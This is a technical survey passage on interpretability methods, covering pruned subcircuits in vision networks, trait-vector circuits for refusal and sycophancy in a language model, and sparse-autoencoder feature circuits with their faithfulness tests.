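Researchers can use subcircuits to test why a neuron is polysemantic. If a filter responds to both cats and cars, it may detect a visual property that cats and cars share but people overlook. Or the network may compute the two responses separately and combine them only at the filter. A subcircuit that preserves the response to cats should also preserve the response to cars in the first case, but not in the second.

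To find suitable filters, Hamblin and colleagues collected each filter's 300 highest activations, at most one per image. They then checked whether the whole layer's activations at those places formed separate clusters. One filter in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

They pruned one subcircuit for the terriers and another for the cylinders at each of 70 sizes, from 50% to 0.5% of the relevant kernels. Correlation is unsuitable when all the activations are high and similar, so they measured the average absolute change in activation and divided it by the original mean. Each subcircuit preserved the original response to its own category down to small sizes, but its response to the other category departed from the original at larger sizes. The two subcircuits shared most of their kernels in the first layer, which detects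 simple edges and spots, but diverged in later layers.

As a control, they split the same images at random into two mixed halves and pruned a subcircuit for each. These subcircuits overlapped heavily and preserved the filter's activations on both halves equally well. The difference between the terrier and cylinder subcircuits therefore comes from the categories, not from pruning on different sets of images. A second filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, gave similar results. Because they selected filters whose images already formed clusters, we cannot infer from these cases how common separate computations are among polysemantic filters.

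The method can also divide a filter with a single meaning into subcircuits. Hamblin and colleagues took a fourth-layer filter that detects concentric circles and tested it on quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles. They then pruned the network to a subcircuit for one arc that strongly activated the filter. This subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. A second subcircuit, for a different angle, shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. The filter had negative activations for square corners, and they found separate subcircuits for the corners too, which suggests that the network uses dedicated connections to tell circles from squares.

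Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, reversed the order of the steps. Instead of sorting the images and then looking for a circuit for each group, they computed activation times gradient for every image and sorted the images by the results:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate a neuron most.
2. For each image, score every neuron in the layer below by its activation times the derivative of the target neuron's activation.
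3. Cluster the 100 lists of scores.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron.

In ResNet-50, this separated one neuron into responses to lipstick and to wild boar. Dreyer and colleagues judged the results with CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. Their clusters were better separated than clusters based on the layer's own activations, probably because those activations also reflect unrelated objects in the image. They never ablated the lower-layer neurons, so their experiments test only how coherent the groups of images are and don't measure circuit faithfulness.

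*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) builds the split into the network itself. Before the nonlinear function, a neuron's value is a weighted sum, so each lower neuron's contribution is exactly its weight times its activation. DUNE clusters these contributions and divides the weights among subunits, one per cluster. Since the divided weights add up to the original weights, the subunits' values add up to the original value on every input. The split network is therefore perfectly faithful, although each subunit may still have more than one meaning. DUNE also traces contributions back only one layer, while Hamblin and colleagues traced their circuits back to the image.

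*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) showed that a vision model's circuits can be made to look different while the target unit keeps its function, so the link between a unit's behaviour and its circuit is not fixed.

### Circuits for whole categories

Researchers at Harvard, where Hamblin and colleagues worked, have since applied the approach to AlexNet's 1,000 category units, each of which gives the network's score for one ImageNet category. The target is therefore a network output, but it is still a single activation, whereas the training loss depends on all 1,000 categories.

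Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, scored each connection by the signal it carries times the gradient of the category unit, averaged over images. Four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. To test a circuit, they ran the full network but replaced the value of one category unit with the value from the circuit. Circuit substitution accuracy is how often the network still recognised that category, minus how often it chose the category for images that didn't contain it. Pruning can shift a unit's overall level, so they also fitted one constant per circuit to correct the shift.

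On new images, their circuits averaged 47.5% with roughly half of the connections left, compared with 52.3% for the full network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) reported much smaller circuits, which reached 85% of the full network's accuracy with a median of 5.0% of the connections. Accuracy peaked at 188% of the full network's with a median of 13.3% left. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, which would make a circuit without those conflicts more accurate.

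The scoring may contribute to this gain. Andrade and Konkle describe averaging signed products and removing the lowest-scoring connections first. This would remove connections that inhibit the category unit before connections that have no effect on it. If the study with the 188% peak used the same method, its circuits would have lost much of their inhibition early in pruning.

Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez addressed this imbalance in the next version, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (2026), by pruning positive and negative connections separately, which they call sign-aware pruning. They also used the extra loss caused by further pruning to decide how much to remove from each layer. The resulting 1,000 circuits, one per category, used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the unpruned network.

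These circuits kept an average of about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, the first fully connected layer. AlexNet's fully connected layers hold more than 90% of its weights, so the 6% figure mainly reflects how far those layers could be pruned. The circuits also overlapped less with each layer. By the sixth layer, the median connection belonged to only 3 of the 1,000 circuits.

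Accuracy is a different goal from faithfulness. Hamblin and colleagues' objective penalises any change from the original activation, even one that leads to a better classification. A circuit that is more accurate than the full network shows that few connections are enough to recognise a category, but it must behave differently from the full network on some inputs.

### Splitting a language model at a trait vector

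In a language model, the target direction can represent a trait of the model's behaviour. Researchers compute this trait vector as the difference between a layer's average activations on examples with the trait and on examples without it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The dot product of the residual stream with the trait vector is called the coordinate. It divides the model's computation in two:

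- A **reconstruction circuit** consists of edges before the chosen layer. Its target is the coordinate, and it has to bring the coordinate back to its clean value after a corruption.
- A **transmission circuit** consists of edges from that layer onwards. It has to carry a deliberate change in the coordinate through to the model's choice of words. Its target is a logit difference between the next tokens that the model prefers with and without the change.

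Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used EAP-IG to find both kinds of circuit and scored each circuit on *F* and *N*. *F* is faithfulness with the corrupted run as the baseline. *N* is the share of the target that the model loses when they corrupt only the circuit. It equals 1 minus the removal score, so a high value is good. They called a circuit faithful if *F* was at least 85%. They used separate sets of questions to estimate the vectors, score the edges, choose the circuit sizes and test the results, which avoids the overlap in Hamblin and colleagues' design.

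### Refusal and sycophancy compared

Refusal had a very compact reconstruction circuit. On 64 new prompts, 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges, or 0.27%, reached *F* = 98.84% and *N* = 93.90%. These edges form complete paths from the model's input to the coordinate. The results for sycophancy were weaker. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used two sycophancy vectors, one from the end of the prompt and one averaged over the response:

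| Coordinate | Edges | Complete paths from the input | *F* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 699 | yes | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Sycophancy, prompt | 3,000 | no | 103.0% | 87.3% |
| Sycophancy, prompt | 16,451 | yes | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy, response | 3,000 | no | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy, response | 14,656 | yes | 77.1% | 69.7% |

For sycophancy, sets of 3,000 edges passed easily as long as they did not have to form complete paths. Edges in the circuit carry values from the clean run, so an edge that leads directly into the coordinate can restore it even if nothing in the circuit would produce that edge's value. Disconnected circuits scored zero in Hamblin and colleagues' experiments, where the circuit had to compute everything from the image, but copying in clean values can hide the same fault. When complete paths were required, the prompt coordinate needed 16,451 edges, and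 the response coordinate missed the 85% threshold at every size tested.

For both traits, the circuit that transmitted the change was small. The refusal circuit had 8,000 edges (4.1% of the candidates), with *F* = 87.05% and *N* = 99.69%. When only this circuit could carry the change in the coordinate, 93.4% of the effect on the model's written responses remained. A random circuit of the same size carried no detectable effect.

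For sycophancy, 2,998 edges reached *F* = 91.63% and *N* = 99.68%, while a random connected circuit reached 0.15% and 3.19%. Another language model rated the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Changing the coordinate lowered the average rating from 80.2 to 38.7. The rating was 39.4 when the change could spread only through the circuit, and 79.7 when it could spread only through the random one. The random controls rule out the possibility that any set of a few thousand edges would give similar results.

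### Restoring the coordinate

A reconstruction circuit might matter for refusal through some other route than the coordinate. To check this, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated a set of edges and then put back only the coordinate. They used the 3,000 highest-scoring edges for this test, a different set from the connected circuit of 699. Their measure was the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, which is positive when refusal is more likely than not:

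| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| Three random edge sets ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated | −9.73 |
| Selected edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.10 |
| Selected edges ablated, whole layer restored | 4.94 |

Restoring the coordinate, which is one number per token, recovered 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%), so the edges affect this measure almost entirely through that coordinate. The full recovery in the last row is only a check on the procedure, because all the ablated edges lie before the restored layer and nothing after it can differ. The test covers a single measure at the end of the prompt, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not conclude that refusal in general depends on one direction.

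They ran a related test for sycophancy with pairs of natural instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for the opposite. They measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a normal one, then replaced parts of the layer's activation with their values under the opposite instruction. Replacing the response coordinate removed 29.7% of the difference in preference between the two instructions. Replacing the rest of the activation removed 48.5%, and replacing all of it removed 80.8%. The coordinate therefore affects sycophancy, but most of the instructions' effect on the answer does not pass through it.

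### Two searches or one

Splitting the model at the trait vector could also be a better way to find an ordinary circuit from input to output. For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined the 699-edge reconstruction circuit to a separately discovered circuit for the later layers. They compared the result with a direct search over the whole model, using the same corruption and the same target:

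| Total edges | *F*, two-stage search | *F*, direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

The direct search needed 21,605 edges to find a connected circuit that was about as faithful (*F* = 86.5%). The two-stage circuit's advantage was about 15 points in *F* but much larger in freely written responses. At 10,699 edges, it preserved 88% of the gap in refusal rates between the clean and corrupted models, while the direct circuit preserved 30%.

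The direct-search circuits in the table did not have to form complete paths. This should have made high scores easier to reach, so it doesn't explain their lower faithfulness. However, the corruption acted on the trait vector, which the two-stage search is organised around. This may have favoured the two-stage search, and a comparison based on natural inputs could give a different result. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not run the matching comparison for sycophancy.

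### Restoring a value is not the same as forming it

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that a reconstruction circuit is specific to the corruption they chose. It contains the edges that restore the coordinate after that corruption, which may not be the edges that compute it on an ordinary prompt.

A circuit can score 100% on both *F* and *N* while leaving out a unit that supplies half of the target activation *f*, if the corruption doesn't change that unit. Let *f* = 2*a* + 2*b*, with *a* = *b* = 1 in the clean run, so that *f* = 4. Suppose the corruption sets *a* to 0 and leaves *b* unchanged, which lowers *f* to 2. A circuit that contains only *a* restores *f* to 4, so *F* = (4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 100%. Corrupting only *a* lowers *f* to 2, so *N* is also 100%. If the corruption had set both units to 0, the same circuit would have had *F* = (2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 50%.

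The sycophancy experiments show a similar gap in a real model. When the corruption changed only the prompt coordinate, a connected circuit of 16,451 edges restored it fully. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu instead compared natural instructions for and against sycophancy, a circuit from the input to the coordinate reached only *F* = 82.9% with 200,000 edges. Natural instructions change much more of the model's activation than one coordinate, and a circuit has to account for all the changes that feed into the target.

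They also found that a few edges can affect behaviour without explaining the response coordinate. Ablating 50 edges chosen from the natural comparison lowered the sycophancy rating from 80.2 to 45.9, compared with 72.0 for a random set of the same size. But those 50 edges restored only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate.

For refusal, they did not trace how an ordinary prompt produces the coordinate. The 699 edges are strong evidence about recovery from one corruption, but it is unknown how many edges form the coordinate on an ordinary prompt. Similarly, the edges in a transmission circuit, which carry a deliberate change in the coordinate, may differ from those that produce the behaviour when nobody intervenes.

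## SAE features as the units of a circuit

The circuits in the previous section consisted of kernels, neurons or edges between whole components. Marks and colleagues instead used SAE features as units, with the model's output as the target, and called the result a sparse feature circuit. They tested the method mainly on subject-verb agreement in two language models, the six-layer Pythia-70M and the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B.

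### Building a sparse feature circuit

In every layer, one SAE covers the attention heads, one the MLP and one the residual stream. The search for a circuit has six steps:

1. Run the model on the clean input. Wherever there is an SAE, replace the activation x with Σ *f*ᵢ(x) **v**ᵢ + **b** + error(x).
2. Run the corrupted input and store its coefficients and error terms.
3. Compute the derivative of the target with respect to every coefficient and every error term.
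4. Multiply each derivative by the difference between the corrupted and the clean value.
5. Average the products over many input pairs, and keep the features and error terms whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
6. Score the edges between these nodes, and keep those above a second threshold.

Step 1 keeps the error term, so the model's output doesn't change. Steps 2 to 4 apply attribution patching to features and error terms. In the agreement task, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

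In step 3, every feature gets a gradient of zero if the software differentiates through the error, which equals x minus the SAE's reconstruction. Raising a feature's coefficient raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Marks and colleagues therefore held the error constant when differentiating with respect to the features, and passed the gradient around the SAE so that it still reached earlier layers. They also averaged the gradients over ten steps (integrated gradients) because the first-order estimates were too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

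An edge's score covers only the direct link between an upstream node *u* and a downstream node *d*:

edge score = (change in *u*) × (direct effect of *u* on *d* per unit) × (effect of *d* on the target per unit)

Suppose corruption lowers *u* by 1.5, each unit of *u* adds 0.4 to *d*, and each unit of *d* adds 0.5 to the logit difference. The edge's score is then −1.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.3. Researchers can use edges to draw the circuit as a diagram, but the faithfulness scores below don't test the edges because Marks and colleagues ablated only nodes.

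### How well gradient scores predict interventions

Many researchers choose SAE features without gradients. They look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, or fit a linear regression, called a linear probe, to predict the behaviour from the features' activity. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared scores from these methods with gradient estimates.

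Even in a tiny model, a feature can correlate with the output without affecting it. Suppose two features always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, so a regression on the first feature predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising the first feature alone doesn't change the output, and its gradient is correctly zero. Guo and colleagues proved the more general result that activity on ordinary prompts can't always determine the effect of an intervention, because the intervention may move the activation in a direction in which it never varies on those prompts.

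Guo and colleagues then tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When they set single features to zero and the output changed, the gradient had predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe had done so in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than random guessing. This is partly because the probe used only the last token position, so it predicted no effect for features that are active only earlier in the prompt, and they counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

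The gradient estimates were almost exact for small changes but inaccurate for large ones. When Guo and colleagues moved the activation along a feature's direction by five times the feature's highest observed value, most estimates were off by more than half. At more ordinary sizes, gradients were still better for choosing features. For every model and task, ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation or probe weights.

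This supports step 5 of the method as a way to rank features. It supports the circuits themselves less strongly, because Guo and colleagues ablated at most ten features at a time, whereas a faithfulness test ablates nearly everything outside the circuit.

### Faithfulness on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues scored their circuits on sentence pairs they had not used in the search. They used mean ablation, with a separate average for each token position, and varied the threshold to get circuits of different sizes. For comparison, they ran the same method with neurons as the units.

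| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error terms needed for most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Features and error terms to ablate to eliminate the performance | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate to eliminate the performance | hundreds | thousands |

These scores leave out the first third of each circuit. Marks and colleagues excluded it because early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used in the search. We therefore don't know whether the method selects the right features in the early layers.

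The circuits that the researchers interpreted were much less faithful than the larger ones. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold to get a small circuit while keeping its faithfulness above 0.2. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both models.

The labels suggest a sensible algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the relative clause begins and ends. The model carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of the current noun phrase from word to word. But this explanation comes from circuits that preserve only about a fifth of the behaviour, and part of that fifth passes through error terms,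 which nobody can label. Marks and colleagues did not interpret the larger circuits that achieved the high faithfulness scores.

### What the error terms do to the score

An error term counts as one node, but it is a whole vector (2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream) and can carry anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. A circuit can therefore appear to need fewer features with a bad SAE than with a good one.

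Suppose the logit difference is the sum of ten separate contributions of 1, so it is 10 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. SAE A captures nine of them with one feature each, and SAE B captures four. Each SAE's error term contains the rest.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the features | 9 | 4 |
| Contribution of the error term | 1 | 6 |
| Nodes needed for a faithfulness of 0.8, error term allowed | 8 | 3 |
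| Highest possible faithfulness without the error term | 0.9 | 0.4 |

SAE B reaches a faithfulness of 0.8 with two features and the error term, and its circuit looks much simpler than SAE A's. Without the error term, SAE B's faithfulness cannot exceed 0.4.

Without the error terms, the SAEs' reconstruction losses accumulate over layers. If each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 residual-stream SAEs kept 95% of the signal that reached it, and these fractions multiplied, only 0.95²⁶ ≈ 26% would be left at the end. A circuit tested without error terms may therefore get a low faithfulness score because of the SAEs, even if the search picked the best features available.

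Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that any circuit could reach, while removing only those of the attention heads and MLPs did less damage. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes the SAEs used for Gemma-2-2B, gives a reason for the difference. Each attention or MLP layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that part is a small error overall, whereas a large error in the residual stream affects all later computation.

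The Pythia-70M SAEs show the same pattern:

| Activation replaced by its reconstruction | Variance explained | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83% to 92% | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| MLP output | 85% to 99% | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85% to 96% | 0.24 to 0.58 |

The three kinds of SAE explain similar shares of the variance, yet the residual-stream SAEs do far more damage, so explained variance is a poor guide to how much of a behaviour runs through the error term. A high figure can also hide poor reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that nearly all the variance in some models lies along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

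Ablating a few features eliminated the models' performance on agreement even when Marks and colleagues left every error term in place. This is evidence against the error terms accounting for most of the performance, as they do with SAE B in the example above, where ablating all four features would still leave 60%. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the error terms alone aren't enough for the task, but the features still need them for full performance. Both would be true if, for example, later layers multiplied a feature's signal by something stored in the error. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that these circuits depend on an uninterpreted remainder, and that reconstruction accuracy doesn't reveal what this remainder does.

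A faithfulness score that includes error terms therefore covers both readable and unreadable units, and it should be reported with how much of the effect passes through each. A score without error terms, as in the Gemma 9B circuits discussed later, tests the SAEs and the search together. To separate the two, researchers can measure the faithfulness of all the features together without error terms. For SAE A, that ceiling is 0.9. If a circuit of seven features scores 0.7, then 0.1 of the shortfall comes from the SAE and 0.2 from the two features left out. In a real model the contributions don't simply add up, so this split is only approximate. When error terms are allowed, a comparison of two SAEs by circuit size alone should carry little weight.

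### Certifying that an SAE can stand in for the model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a formal test of whether an SAE can do without its error term. They replaced the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. They also restricted this stand-in to a pool of features that had been among the most active on a separate set of texts. They then proved an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

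model's loss ≤ stand-in's loss + reconstruction gap + Δ × mismatch rate

The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model running on the reconstruction. The mismatch rate is how often a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that one text can cause. With a finite sample, the limit also includes a margin for sampling error.

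The SAE passes if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. At layer 30 of that model, the stand-in's loss was 6.21, the gap 0.92 and the mismatch rate 0.0029. With Δ at about 17, the limit is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 ≈ 7.2 bits before the sampling margin, so the SAE passes easily. Earlier layers did much worse:

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Stand-in's loss (bits) | Limit before sampling margin (bits) | Same top prediction as the original model |
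|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 67% |

Four of the eight layers tested, those up to layer 16, can't pass with any amount of data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced this to less accurate reconstructions in the early layers and to the layers after them amplifying the errors, in some cases within one or two steps. The results depended much less on the layer in GPT-2 small, so this pattern doesn't hold for early layers in general. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, whatever rule its training had used, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

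Passing this test is only weak evidence that an SAE preserves what a circuit needs. The SAE at layer 20 passes, although the stand-in agrees with the original model's top prediction only 36% of the time and has a loss of 8.7 bits, compared with 5.3 for the original. The test also averages over ordinary web text, so an SAE could pass and still lose a detail that a circuit depends on, such as whether a subject is plural. Failing is stronger evidence, because if replacing one layer ruins the model's predictions, a circuit without error terms that includes this layer and many others is unlikely to be faithful.

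An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from known features. Three common types of SAE, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. In the other version, every type found only the most frequent features. Recovering features from real activations may be easier or harder, but a faithful circuit of SAE features could consist of directions that the model doesn't use as units.

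### Features compared with neurons

The large advantage of features over neurons in Marks and colleagues' results depends on their definition of a neuron as any single position in an activation vector, including an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues argue that positions in the output are poor units. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives each one a role of its own, but the projection back to the residual stream spreads its effect over thousands of output positions. Preserving one neuron's effect may therefore require keeping a great many of those positions.

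Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons inside the MLPs as units. They searched for circuits on 300 sentence pairs per task and scored them on 40 others, with mean ablation and the logit difference as the target. These neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but with integrated gradients they were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

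Relevance patching (RelP), a different scoring method, closed the remaining gap. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a unit by a gradient, but it simplifies the model during the backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each MLP as constants, which leaves a mostly linear model. It also halves the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two signals. If *y* = *a* × *b* and *a* and *b* are both 3, then *y* is 9, but value times gradient gives 9 for each factor, or 18 in total. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 9. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in these experiments. The final ablation tests still run on the unmodified model.

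With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and removal scores, and Arora and colleagues conclude that roughly 100 neurons are enough to control the model's choice of verb. If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because the search could include their error terms as nodes, while neurons have no error term. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results, and larger SAE dictionaries made little difference.

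These numbers have a narrow scope because the task is short and repetitive and only MLP neurons were units. The attention heads kept working normally in every neuron circuit. Marks and colleagues' circuits also had to account for attention, so their 100 nodes are not comparable with these 200 neurons.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared features with MLP neurons on six other tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating an average of 226 features damaged a task about as much as ablating 2,242 neurons. The damage was also about equally specific to the task, although for most tasks few features or neurons recurred from one example to the next.

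Part of this tenfold difference comes from the budgets. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000, but only the top 10% of features with a nonzero score, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The sizes alone therefore don't show that removing 226 well-chosen neurons would do less damage. However, Li and Subramani held the error terms at their clean values, which left up to 53% of a layer's variance untouched and may have protected the model from the loss of the features. Their test also measures only what breaks when the circuit is missing, while Arora and colleagues also measured what the circuit can do alone.

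The other argument for features is that people can understand them. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate units from Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. Features from the agreement circuits averaged 62 and neurons averaged 30. But these were neurons in Marks and colleagues' broad sense, so the ratings are weak evidence about the neurons inside MLPs that did well in the later comparison. Arora and colleagues found neurons with clear roles, including one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that they could use to switch most answers from a state's capital to the state itself. But they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

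Features have proved useful for editing models, and this use doesn't depend on a faithfulness score. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected the features in each classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, 55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, such as male nurses, rose from 24% to 76% in Pythia-70M and from 18% to 50% in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect.

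Ablating neurons instead gave only 42% and 6%, even though Marks and colleagues used balanced data to help select them. Shi and colleagues note that this comparison changed both the unit and the ablation value, since it set features to zero and neurons to their mean. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the neurons inside the MLPs, which would be the fairer test.

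## SAE features as the target of a circuit

An SAE feature can also be the target of a circuit. Suppose a feature in layer 4 promotes plural verbs and is active on "The parents". A researcher may want to know which layer 3 features switch it on, whatever the model goes on to predict. With one SAE at each layer, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Decode the layer 3 coefficients into an activation vector.
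2. Run the model forward from layer 3 to layer 4.
3. Encode the result with the layer 4 SAE, which gives every feature a raw score and then applies its selection rule (ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK).

Together, these steps make the later coefficients a function of the earlier ones, so a researcher can differentiate one with respect to the other. For the raw score, the chain rule gives

derivative of later score *j* with respect to earlier coefficient *i* = **e**ⱼ · *J* **v**ᵢ

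Here **v**ᵢ is the earlier feature's direction, *J* contains the derivatives of the layer 4 activation with respect to the layer 3 activation, and **e**ⱼ contains the later feature's encoder weights. As before, multiplying the derivative by the change in the earlier coefficient estimates the effect of ablating the earlier feature.

Unlike a dense direction such as the trait vectors above, an SAE feature also has to pass the selection rule after this calculation, and gradients handle that step badly.

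### Thresholds and rivals

A ReLU feature with a score of −0.1 has a coefficient of zero and a gradient of zero. If an ablation raises its score to 0.2, the gradient predicts no change. The error is small because the coefficient rises gradually from zero.

JumpReLU makes the error in a gradient-based estimate larger. If a feature's threshold is 1.0, raising its score from 0.95 to 1.05 raises its coefficient from 0 to 1.05. The derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the estimate leaves out the jump at the threshold.

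TopK has no fixed threshold. As *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out, whether a TopK feature is active depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose the later SAE keeps the two highest of three scores. An earlier feature has a coefficient of 2, and its derivatives for the later scores are 0.1, 0.05 and −0.02. Ablating it has these effects:

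| Later feature | Score before | Score after | True change in coefficient | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.00 | 2.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Q | 1.20 | 1.10 | −1.20 | −0.10 |
| R | 1.15 | 1.19 | +1.19 | 0 |

R replaces Q, although neither score moved by more than 0.1. R rose by 0.04 and would not have overtaken Q if Q had stayed at 1.20, so R is active partly because Q fell. The prediction misses most of the true change, with an error vector 95% as long as the change vector.

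Differentiating the score instead of the coefficient gives inactive features a usable gradient, but it doesn't show whether the feature is selected. The choice of target also affects faithfulness. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0, and its score is 1.5 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that produces a score of 0.9 has a faithfulness of 0.6 if the target is the score, and 0 if the target is the coefficient. Under TopK, a circuit can lose most of the feature's score and still keep the feature active if competing features lose more.

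### SCALAR

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) measures how many connections between two SAEs a model needs, mainly using a four-layer toy model trained on Shakespeare. A connection, or edge, links one feature in the earlier SAE to one in the later SAE, so there are 262,144 possible edges between two SAEs of 512 features each.

The edge ranking uses integrated gradients on the decode, run and encode function, with all the earlier coefficients increasing together from zero to their actual values in five steps. Each edge's score is the root mean square of the results over 576 samples. A second set of samples gave almost the same scores.

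Integrated gradients still miss the jumps that occur when TopK switches a feature on. Suppose TopK keeps one feature, another feature has a constant score of 1, and the target feature's score rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the path. The target is inactive for the first half of the path, so the gradient of its coefficient is zero there. Integrating the gradient over the second half gives 1, but the coefficient ends at 2. The integral leaves out the coefficient's jump from 0 to 1 when the target's score passes the other feature's.

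To test a subcircuit with only the top *n* edges, Fillingham and colleagues computed each later feature separately:

1. Set every earlier feature that has no remaining edge to this later feature to zero.
2. Decode, run the model forward and encode again.
3. Save the coefficient of this one later feature and discard the others.

They then combined the saved coefficients, ran the rest of the model and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Each later feature has its own run, in which TopK compares it with other features computed from the same reduced inputs. The combined result can therefore contain more or fewer active features than TopK would keep.

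The absolute SCALAR score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against the number of edges, so lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible edges. Fillingham and colleagues compared ordinary TopK SAEs with Jacobian SAEs and their own Staircase SAEs. Jacobian SAEs add a training penalty on the derivatives of later coefficients with respect to earlier ones. In Staircase SAEs, each layer reuses the dictionaries of all earlier layers and adds new features.

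| Part of the model between the SAEs | Alternative to TopK | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Jacobian | 8.5% lower | 8.5% lower |
| MLP and the residual stream around it | Staircase | 19.2% lower | 59.7% lower |
| Whole transformer block | Staircase | 29.5% higher | 63.2% lower |

Most of the Staircase SAEs' relative advantage comes from dividing the absolute score by the number of possible edges. Across the last transformer block, they have 20 times as many possible edges as the TopK pair. Their absolute score there is about 2.3 times as high, which is worse, but after the division their relative score is 89% better. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive features can artificially improve the relative score. The 38.7% gain they report in GPT-2 small is also on the relative score.

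The Jacobian SAEs did better than TopK in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last, even though Fillingham and colleagues had chosen the penalty for each layer by its SCALAR score.

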